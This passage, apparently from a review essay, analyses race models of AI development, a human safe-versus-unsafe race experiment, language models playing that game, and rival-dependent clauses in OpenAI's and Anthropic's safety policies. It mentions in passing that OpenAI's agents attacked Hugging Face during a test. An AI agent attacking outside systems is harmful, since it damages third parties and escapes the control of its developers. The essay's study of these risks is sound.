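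Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, $\lambda^{\text{eff}}$. This is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold exactly as valuable to the firms as the actual hazard does. Theorem 1 covers equilibria in which firms respond only to the current capabilities and the current threshold, and it divides them into three cases:

- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}} < (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, racing is an equilibrium, and there is none in which firms that start level at the threshold pace forever.
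- If $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta) \le \lambda^{\text{eff}} \le (1-g)\alpha$, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If $\lambda^{\text{eff}} > (1-g)\alpha$, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ and $g=1/2$, the lower cutoff is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and the upper cutoff is $0.5 \times 2 = 1.0$.

The lower cutoff comes from comparing two firms that both race with two that both pace. Racing makes each firm faster by $1-g=0.5$, and when both race, their profits grow faster by $0.5 \times (2-1)=0.5$. If the hazard is below 0.5, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the safety they give up. They then race because they both prefer to, so building trust between them would not slow them down, and the only reason to object is the harm to everyone else.

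The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will develop at full speed whatever the leader does. By slowing to the threshold speed, the leader gives up growth of $0.5 \times 2=1.0$ in its own profit and gets nothing from its rival in return. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard above 1.0.

When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is at the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, so it earns about 35 percent more. If racing at once is worth 100 to the leader, slowing down until the rival catches up and then racing is worth about 98.5. Slowing down would be worth about 107 if both firms paced once the rival had caught up. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects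 its rival to do when they are level.

The unit of time for these hazards is arbitrary. The example uses a discount rate of 3, so if firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year, one unit is 30 years and the cutoffs are disaster risks of about 1.7 and 3.3 percent a year. Profits in a joint race would then grow by only about 3.3 percent a year. Firms that expected faster growth from racing would tolerate more danger, because both cutoffs rise with $\alpha$ if $\beta$ is fixed. But the model requires the profits of two racing firms to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so it may not describe a period in which AI companies expect their profits to multiply within a few years.

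Faster safety research favors pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so a constant hazard of 0.9, which previously allowed both equilibria, now rules out racing. The firms have less to gain from racing when the pace that safety allows is already close to full speed. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises slowly enough as the frontier moves past the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

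The firms in Theorem 1 respond only to the current situation, so the theorem leaves out promises and retaliation. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that remember the past and threaten to race forever if either departs from pacing. When the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can keep two level firms pacing exactly when both prefer pacing to racing. This condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, so retaliation does not extend pacing to less dangerous technologies. All these results assume that each firm sees its rival's speed immediately, and a delay in seeing it makes pacing harder to sustain.

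### When the leader waits for the laggard

In the safe equilibrium, the laggard develops at full speed while it is behind. The hazard depends only on the frontier, so a firm below the frontier can advance without adding danger. Advancing raises the laggard's profit and development costs nothing, so it has no reason to go slowly. Closing the gap quickly also makes the leader more willing to wait. The laggard has to slow down only when it draws level, because it could then push the frontier forward itself.

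By waiting, the leader accepts a temporary loss in return for safety later. For example, the hazard might jump to 0.9 as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and then stay there, with the other values as before. While the laggard catches up, the leader loses a little by waiting, because it gives up growth of 1.0 to avoid a hazard of 0.9. Once the two are level and both pace, each gives up growth of only 0.5 to avoid the same hazard, so both gain. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the wait is short.

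With these values, a leader at the threshold waits if its lead is below about 0.29, that is, if it earns less than about 2.4 times as much as its rival. With a larger lead, it races forever. These figures are not in the paper but follow from its formulas. If the hazard were above 1.0, the leader would gain as soon as it began to wait, and it would wait however far behind its rival was.

In this model, a rival close behind makes the race safer because the leader gives up little growth before both can pace. A company four months behind might be worth waiting for, but one two years behind would not be unless the danger was very high. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader takes fewer precautions as its rival gets closer.

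The leader will wait only if the frontier has not moved too far ahead of safety research. If it has, waiting would require both firms to stop and live with the danger until the threshold catches up. In the same example, two level firms stop if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, but race forever if they are further above it. Firms may be harder to stop the longer they have been racing. When the hazard rises gradually instead of jumping, a leader above the threshold may race a little further before it stops and lets its rival catch up.

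### Whether a pause ends the danger

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a system that is too advanced for the available safety methods remains dangerous for as long as it exists, so pausing development does not remove the danger. For example, a company that stopped training new models would still face this kind of risk if thieves could steal its existing models.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that danger comes from developing a technology, not from using it. In their model, disaster occurs if the technology reaches some unknown level of capability. A firm that stops below that level can keep earning money from its existing systems without further risk. Their starkest example is loss of control, in which an AI system passes an unknown threshold and then improves itself rapidly, leading to human extinction. Only the more advanced firm can be the first to reach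 a new level, so the trailing firm again adds no danger while it remains behind.

Stopping is permanent in this model, and each firm sees at once whether the other has stopped. Neither firm continues past the point where the growth in profit from further development no longer outweighs the hazard. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and prefer to stop too.

Pausing could be less useful if safety research depends on further development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once a risky technology exists, standing still is not perfectly safe. Further development may bring technical solutions sooner, and it makes society richer and so more willing to pay for safety. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* excludes this possibility because its threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. If researchers need the newest systems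 to learn how to make them safe, a leader that waited would also slow the threshold's rise and so gain less by waiting.

### Whose system causes the disaster

Stafford and colleagues warned most about a laggard that is capable but frustrated. This laggard is not dangerous in the other models, mainly because those models use different assumptions about whose system can cause a disaster and what happens to a developer that loses.

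| Model | Whose system can cause a disaster | Does a loser keep competing? | What happens as the laggard gets closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford and colleagues | That of any player that deploys | No | The risk falls if enmity and low-tech performance are high, but may rise if they are not |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | No | The leader gives up safety |
| Fudenberg and Koh | The most advanced firm's | Yes | The leader becomes more willing to wait |

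When any developer's haste can cause a disaster, the laggard is dangerous in its own right. Stafford and colleagues give historical examples that fit this assumption. Pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories, and criminals stole and used cyberweapons that the US government had developed. American and Soviet early-warning systems brought the world close to war by falsely reporting nuclear attacks. None of these incidents required the country responsible to be ahead of its rival. The same would be true if an AI system analyzing intelligence data wrongly concluded that an attack was imminent. OpenAI's agents also didn't need to be the most advanced in the world to attack Hugging Face in July.

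Other dangers come only from the most advanced system. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear reaction might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere or the hydrogen in the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some physicists working on the bomb remained worried until the first test in 1945. If the danger had been real, it would have come only from the first country to build a bomb. Stafford and colleagues mention that the United States decided to use the technology partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing a bomb of its own. A rival can thus push the leader into taking a risk that the rival cannot yet take itself. Loss of control over an AI more capable than any before it would be a danger of this kind.

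This distinction affects which developers a safety rule needs to cover. A rule could apply to the leader alone if only frontier systems are dangerous, provided it extended to the trailing developer once that developer caught up. But if any developer can cause harm by rushing, such a rule would miss the trailing developer, which has the most reason to cut corners.

Chance also works differently in these models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a developer can win the race through a lucky deployment, but a laggard in Armstrong and colleagues' model has no similar gamble to take if it knows it cannot profitably undercut the leader.

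### How final it is to lose

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that falls behind keeps earning money and can catch up later. It would lose those profits in a disaster, so it has its own reason to pace once it draws level. Tan's preemption model assumes the opposite, that the second developer gets almost nothing. Economists usually expect a firm to delay an irreversible investment that may fail, because it can learn more in the meantime. In Tan's model, a developer that waits spends the time on safety research, which makes its system more likely to be safe, but the fear of coming second removes most of the value of waiting.

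Suppose a system costs 10 to deploy and has an even chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer 100. By Tan's formulas, a developer that considered only its own expected gain would wait until the prize was worth more than 120, but one that feared losing the prize to a rival would deploy as soon as it was worth more than 20. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that in a large enough market, firms race to artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

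Sharing the prize gives developers less reason to rush. If the second developer in Tan's model received a quarter of the prize, the fearful developer would rush only if the prize were worth more than 40, instead of 20. If the two shared it equally, neither would have any reason to rush. One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, a promise by developers to give away a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues add such a clause to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Developers then mind losing less, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

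Suppose a clause requires the winner to give half of its prize to good causes in the earlier example, where the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. If developers consider such a donation 40 percent as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to about 0.31, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64. The clause works only if developers believe the winner will keep its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

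None of the three models in the table includes both danger from every developer's system and competition that continues after one side falls behind. That combination may best describe AI companies today. Their systems can already do harm whether or not they are the most advanced, and a company that releases the second-best system usually goes on to build another.

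## What people and companies do when they fall behind

Economists have often tested in the laboratory whether people take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reviews contests in which participants often gambled more when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took nearly everything. The effect also depended on the rules and on how earlier rounds had gone. Few of these experiments let players trade safety for speed repeatedly in one race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han designed a game that does, and ran it online between June 2024 and July 2025.

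### A race between two people

Each participant represented a company racing one other company for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

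Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe development, whatever the rival did. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it. Unsafe moves carried a risk only after the race, when a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

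Calculations that are not in the paper show how strong the temptation to choose Unsafe was. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step and could expect about 99 points, even with a maximum risk of 90 percent. Losing was also nearly as bad as a setback. Winners could earn about 110 to 120 points and losers about 5 to 17, which puts enmity between roughly 0.86 and 0.96. The models in the earlier sections predict the most corner-cutting when enmity is this high, so a trailing player had a strong reason to take the risk.

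Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict their moves. The data supported neither. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. A winner who played this way had about a 34 percent chance of a setback in the 60 percent group and a 51 percent chance in the 90 percent group.

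The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing the first results. Its members chose Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time, but they are hard to compare with the other groups because they played later and 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for background and attitude to risk. The lowest risk also changed the players' incentives, because two players who always chose Unsafe would have expected slightly more points than two who always chose Safe, 61 instead of 59.

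### How much position mattered

The paper's title comes from a further, exploratory analysis. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how people had played, which makes a chance result more likely. They examined 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, from the second round on, to see what in the earlier rounds predicted an Unsafe move.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. Players were more likely to choose it if the rival had just done so, with a coefficient of 0.607 ($p=0.002$). If the probability of an Unsafe move were otherwise 50 percent, a coefficient of this size would raise it to about 65 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of regression that allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that type of regression, the coefficient falls to 0.282 ($p=0.057$), so some of what looks like imitation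 may come from lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker. Each step ahead lowered the log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296 ($p=0.048$), which would reduce an even chance to about 43 percent. The result is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only when the analysis controls for the player's first move. Without that control, the coefficient is $-0.238$ ($p=0.113$), and in the registered type of regression it is $-0.286$ ($p=0.064$).

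These coefficients also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the players had chosen independently, both would have chosen Safe in about one round in six. Adding the paper's coefficients gives the effect of position in the other cases.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an Unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
| The player chose Safe and the rival Unsafe | −8% |
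| The player chose Unsafe and the rival Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were therefore, if anything, more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. A simpler regression with one effect of position for all cases also gives a small positive coefficient, but it is not significant at the usual level. The paper's title goes well beyond what these results support.

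The effect of being ahead or behind is hard to isolate because Unsafe moves are faster. Players who prefer Unsafe moves tend to get ahead and then keep choosing them, which can hide any tendency of trailing players to gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the coefficients do not show what one round's moves cause in the next.

The rules give trailing players a second reason to choose Unsafe. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so a player too far behind to catch up earns 1.4 extra points per round from Unsafe moves at no risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a competitor with no chance of catching up waits. Even a strong effect of position in this experiment could therefore come from people who had given up on the prize.

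The risk in the experiment was also private, meaning that a setback harmed only the player who suffered it. Players therefore didn't have to fear a rival's carelessness or limit their own risks to protect each other. As a result, the experiment provides little evidence about a race in which one developer's mistake could be a disaster for everyone. Stafford and colleagues expected trailing players to gamble with private risks too, so the weak result is still relevant to their prediction about those risks.

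Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who tend to copy whichever strategies earn more. Some always choose Safe or always Unsafe, and others start with one or the other and then copy the rival's last move. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulation's main predictions: 99 percent Unsafe moves at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent, and 2 percent at 90 percent. The real participants, by contrast, played the same way at 60 percent as at 90 percent. The simulation fits their behavior better if its players respond only weakly to earnings and often try strategies at random. None of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so even a good fit would not show that falling behind makes people reckless.

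### Language models in the same race

Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues had language models play the same game. They compared seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the human participants over the first five rounds. The share of Unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. Most models tended to repeat a few patterns of play, while people varied much more. Claude Opus 5, for example, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's games, however, fitted none of the common patterns.

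A model can produce a plausible series of moves without understanding the game, so the researchers also tested comprehension. They asked an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 685 questions about the rules and about races in progress. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time, updated it after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison didn't take this test, so the results don't show how well they understood the race.

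The way the game was presented affected how models played, even when the rules stayed the same. When the researchers showed a model the immediate consequences of each move, its share of Unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent. In another test, they replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q and used different stories to describe the game. The stories changed Qwen's choices when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. Qwen also failed the comprehension test for this version, so its moves there are weak evidence of its strategy.

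Instructions about the character of the company's executive had the largest effect. Describing the executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points across the seven models tested this way, five of which were in the main comparison. Among the human participants, attitudes to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play.

Pham and colleagues examined how position affected choices in races of three to five players, but only with two small OpenAI models. When the researchers did not describe the executive's character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when last. When they described the executive as willing to take risks, the order reversed, to 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for players in last place. The paper's explanation is that players who frequently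 choose Unsafe move into the lead by doing so, a difficulty that also affects the human data. With GPT-5.4-nano, position made little difference, at 84 percent for leaders and 87 percent for players in last place.

Adding players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano's share of Unsafe moves was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed too, so the researchers could not isolate the effect of having more rivals.

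This study is weaker evidence about companies than the human experiment. Nothing was at stake for the models, and a sentence about the executive's character could change their play more than the state of the race did. A company's choice also depends on what its managers, engineers and investors want, and on what regulators will allow. The results would apply more directly if a company let a language model decide when to release a product.

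### Company rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have also stated in advance how they may respond to rivals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a system needs once it has them. At least two of these policies, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tie the company's precautions to what other developers do.

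OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, OpenAI defines a High level, which calls for strong safeguards before release, and a Critical level, which calls for them during development as well. The framework's section on marginal risk deals with a rival that develops or releases a system at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if:

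- it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- it publicly acknowledges the change
- it keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

This reasoning resembles that of the developer in an earlier section, who compared the risk of disaster with and without its own shortcut. If a rival has already made a dangerous capability widely available, one more system with weaker safeguards may add little to the danger. The last condition keeps OpenAI's safeguards from falling below the rival's. It does not stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards after another developer does, because OpenAI only has to stay above the least careful developer with a capable enough system.

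The first company to reach one of these levels cannot use this exception, because no rival has a comparable system yet. A later company can use it if an earlier one was careless. The exception can therefore give more freedom to the trailing developer, which, in the models, also has more reason to use it.

Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group also considers the risk that other companies' systems already create when it judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient. None of the three conditions applies to this step, so a rival's conduct could influence a decision without any public announcement. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

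OpenAI's post announcing the change, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that has developed one without releasing it, which would be much harder for OpenAI to confirm. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on complying with new laws in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach.

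Until version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt in any case from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

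An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' progress or safeguards would create additional commitments.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
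| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can argue this for their own models | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but without necessarily delaying |

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in a close race where even one capable competitor is careless, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and cannot say that all its competitors have contained the risk. This situation may be common when several companies compete, and it is also where competition reduces safety the most in several of the models.

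OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival, whereas Anthropic can be obliged to raise its own if its rivals are careful. Anthropic's rule gives competitors some reason to show that they are careful, because good evidence from all of them would commit Anthropic to delay until it had caught up on safety. But competitors may not provide this evidence, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information to know which situation applies and will have to use its judgment.

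Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps all three commitments and adds that the company would strongly consider a pause in cases the commitments do not cover. It also narrows the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which Anthropic had intended to match its definition of a highly capable model. Under the new wording, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. If the definition of a highly capable model changes in the same way, the commitments to delay will apply later than they otherwise would.

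GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason for the rewrite. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The safety tax could have distorted how Anthropic measured danger as well as how it responded. Competitors with similar rules might face the same temptation, especially if they could not risk losing more time.

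Some readers may have thought Anthropic's old policy was more binding than it was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The old policy therefore already depended on what rivals did, and the rewrite made this explicit.

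### Safety practice and competitive position

These policies show that companies expect competition to affect their precautions, but not whether companies that are behind are less careful. Comparing the strength of companies' published safety practices with their position in the race may not settle this, because published practice can differ from conduct. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its unconditional commitment and, according to Amodei, began to hold back its Mythos model. In a ranking based on the policy, the company would have scored lower just as it was accepting a costly delay.

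The best-known cases from 2026 don't consistently show leaders being careful and trailing developers being reckless. OpenAI was among the leading developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. This need not contradict the models, because OpenAI may have taken precautions that it wrongly thought were enough. More capable agents can also do more harm when safeguards fail, so a leader could have more serious incidents than its rivals even if it took more care.

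Anthropic's delays and OpenAI's pause in 2026 fit the prediction that a leader has less reason to gamble. But both companies were near the front, so these decisions don't show what a company further behind would have done.

A delay by a trailing company would also be hard to interpret. It might mean that the company takes safety seriously even though it is losing, which would be evidence against the prediction. The models do predict a delay if the company is too far behind to win, because a few more weeks would then make little difference to it. Or the product might not be good enough yet, and safety might be a more attractive explanation to give investors.

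Caution can also affect a company's position in the race, as Amodei thought it probably had when Anthropic held back Mythos. Careful companies may fall behind because they are careful, while those that skip tests move ahead. Comparing safety and position across companies would then make trailing companies look cautious, even if each became less careful whenever it fell behind.

Other differences between companies add to the problem. Founders who worry more about disasters may choose both a different strategy and stricter rules. Rich companies can pay for large safety teams, and journalists and governments scrutinize well-known ones more closely. Companies that disclose their accidents look more dangerous than those that keep quiet. Because there are only a handful of leading companies, one unusual case could create an apparent pattern.

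A more informative study would follow the same company over time and compare its precautions when it is ahead with those when it is behind. The lead changes often enough to make this possible, but the company's own caution may have caused some of the changes. A better test would use changes that the company neither caused nor expected. For example, a rival might unexpectedly release a much better model in the second week of a company's six scheduled weeks of safety tests. If companies regularly cut their tests short after such surprises, but not at other times, competition would be the likely cause.

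For this test, researchers would need dated records of how long the company planned to run its safety tests, how long it actually ran them, and any failures it decided to accept. The records would also have to show how far behind the company believed it was, since its decision depends on that belief and outsiders see mainly released models. Records of staff and computing power would show whether the company had kept its testing schedule but moved resources away from safety research. Companies have little reason to publish such details, although outside evaluators might be able to collect them in confidence.

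Laboratory experiments could separate some of these causes more easily. Researchers could give one player a head start at random, so that earlier Unsafe moves would not determine who was ahead. They could make losers as liable to a setback as winners, which would remove the risk-free gain from Unsafe play for those who had given up. They could also let either player's setback wipe out both players' earnings, to test the effect of fearing a shared disaster. Fernández Domingos and Han propose longer races and experiments with monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, to see whether these could protect trailing players from the pressure to catch up through unsafe development.

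## How a verifiable safety standard removes the gain from cheating

Competitors may never give Anthropic the evidence that would oblige it to match their precautions. A verifiable standard would help to provide that evidence. It can change a trailing developer's choice through deterrence, which leaves the developer worse off if it breaches the standard, and through assurance, which shows the developer that its rivals bear the safety tax too.

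### Deterrence and assurance

Suppose a standard requires the six weeks of tests from the earlier example. Inspectors catch a company that skips them with probability $q$, and wrongly accuse a company that ran them with probability $f$. In both cases the company pays a penalty $F$, measured on the same scale as enmity. Skipping the tests raises the expected penalty from $fF$ to $qF$, so the company complies when

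$$(q-f)F \ge e(w-p)-(1-e)(D-d).$$

The right side is the company's net gain from skipping the tests, as in the single decision described earlier. The numbers continue that example and do not come from a published model. A company with an enmity of 0.6 gained 0.08 by skipping its tests. If the penalty is 0.4, or two thirds as bad as losing the race, $q-f$ must be at least 0.20. Inspectors who catch 30 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse 10 percent of honest companies would meet this threshold.

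Even when deterrence works, false alarms give honest companies a reason to oppose the standard. With those inspectors, an honest company would lose 0.04 on average to undeserved penalties. Inspectors who accused honest companies as often as cheats would deter nobody, however large the penalty. Detection without a penalty doesn't deter anyone either, because a company caught skipping its tests would only have to run them after all and so would lose nothing by trying.

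Assurance works by raising $p$, the company's chance of winning if it is careful. Suppose the standard requires longer tests for more advanced systems, which slows the leader too and raises a careful laggard's chance of winning from 10 to 20 percent. If skipping the tests still gives the laggard a 30 percent chance, its net gain from skipping them falls to $0.6 \times 0.10 - 0.4 \times 0.10 = 0.02$, and $q-f$ needs to be only 0.05. If $p$ were above about 23 percent, the laggard would run the tests even without inspections.

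However, a leader that slows down is easier to overtake by cheating. The table shows what happens if the standard also raises $w$, the cheat's chance of winning.

| Laggard wins if careful | Laggard wins if it cheats | Net gain from cheating | Smallest $q-f$ that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 45% | 0.11 | 0.28 |

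In the last row, the standard makes cheating more tempting. Whether assurance helps depends largely on how soon the leader learns of a breach and can speed up again. A laggard that expects a quick response has little to gain from cheating against a leader that has slowed down.

The penalty must also arrive in time. A company that has won a decisive lead may be able to ignore a fine, and one that gambled and lost may have no money left to pay it.

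### How soon rivals must find out

The monitoring lag is the time between a developer's breach of a rule and its rivals' discovery of it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add such a lag to their model of racing and pacing. Each firm keeps a new model internal for a fixed time $L$ before deploying it, and its rival can't see how capable the model is until then. Profits and danger depend only on deployed models. If one firm secretly begins to race, its rival keeps pacing for a time $L$ and then races as well. The cheating firm's lead stops growing once the rival deploys the models it built while racing, but the firm never loses that lead.

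The lag $L$ matters only when the effective hazard is between a lower and an upper cutoff. The firms cannot sustain pacing below the lower cutoff, however short the lag, and they can pace at or above the upper cutoff, however long it is. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium exactly when $L$ is at most a critical lag $L^*$, the lag at which secret racing is worth as much as pacing.

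With the earlier values of $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, $g=1/2$ and a discount rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 0.4 per unit of the firm's initial profit. If the hazard above the safety threshold is a constant $\lambda$, racing in secret is worth

$$B(L)=\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-e^{-(1.5+\lambda)L}\left(\frac{1}{1.5+\lambda}-\frac{1}{2+\lambda}\right).$$

At a hazard of 0.9, this value is about 0.345 if the rival discovers the breach at once and 0.417 if it never does. It reaches 0.4 at a critical lag of about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, the critical lag is only about 0.09. The table applies the same formula to other hazards and also shows how much more the cheating developer would earn than its rival from then on.

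| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | Cheat's lasting advantage in profit at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 149% |
| 1.0 or more | Any | No limit |

Monitoring therefore has to be fastest when the danger is just great enough for both firms to prefer pacing. This is a problem for a real agreement, because the companies that doubt the danger will also need the closest monitoring.

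The unit of time is arbitrary here too. If firms discount future profits by 10 percent a year, the critical lags are about 18 years at a hazard of 0.9 and 2.6 years at 0.6, but this assumes that profits grow by only a few percent a year. If growth, danger and discounting were all ten times faster, the lags would be about 22 months and three months. The percentages in the last column would stay the same, so they are a better guide to what an agreement can tolerate.

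Fast monitoring makes restraint possible but can't guarantee it, because racing by both firms remains an equilibrium at every lag. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, and they mention an embedded evaluator such as METR as one way to do this.

The assumption that only deployed models are dangerous is hard to defend now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face during a test. If internal systems can cause disasters, a breach of the standard may do damage before any rival learns of it. A delay in detection that is short enough to deter cheating may still be too long to prevent harm.

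### When stopping is permanent

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again. The paper also considers the case where the firm's rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger its rival creates.

If news travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain sooner or later. In the paper's main example, this happens when the average delay is longer than 15 units of time, or 15 years if the discount rate is 10 percent a year. This seemingly generous limit depends on an example that also assumes a hazard of 1, or about a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing. Most companies would need little persuading to stop if they believed the risk was that high.

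Faster news leads to a different problem, because each firm would like the other to stop first. Suppose the average delay is one year. The paper's formulas then give these values for a firm, in years of its current profit:

- 10 if both firms stop at once
- 6.9 if its rival has already stopped, and it races until it finds out
- 4.7 if it stops first and its rival follows on finding out
- 1.2 if both race forever.

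Each firm may therefore keep racing for a while, hoping the other will give in. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot past the point where the firms would stop with perfect information is at most roughly proportional to the average delay. The race then ends in finite time in every equilibrium. This result is stronger than the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where racing remains a possible outcome even with fast monitoring.

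Faster detection can also backfire when firms distrust each other. Suppose each firm believes its rival has only about an 8 percent chance of being rational and will otherwise never stop. If detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average, the two can still agree to stop on a set date, because waiting for proof would take too long and be too dangerous. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting is quick and safe enough that both firms wait for the other to stop first, and every equilibrium is an endless race. Below about seven months, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow.

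With these values, the trap exists only if firms see a chance of about 7 to 12 percent that their rival is rational, so it is probably not a strong argument against monitoring. The trap does suggest that a modest improvement in monitoring may achieve nothing when trust is very low. AI companies can also resume development after a pause, which makes stopping first less risky than in this model.

### How long an agreement can last

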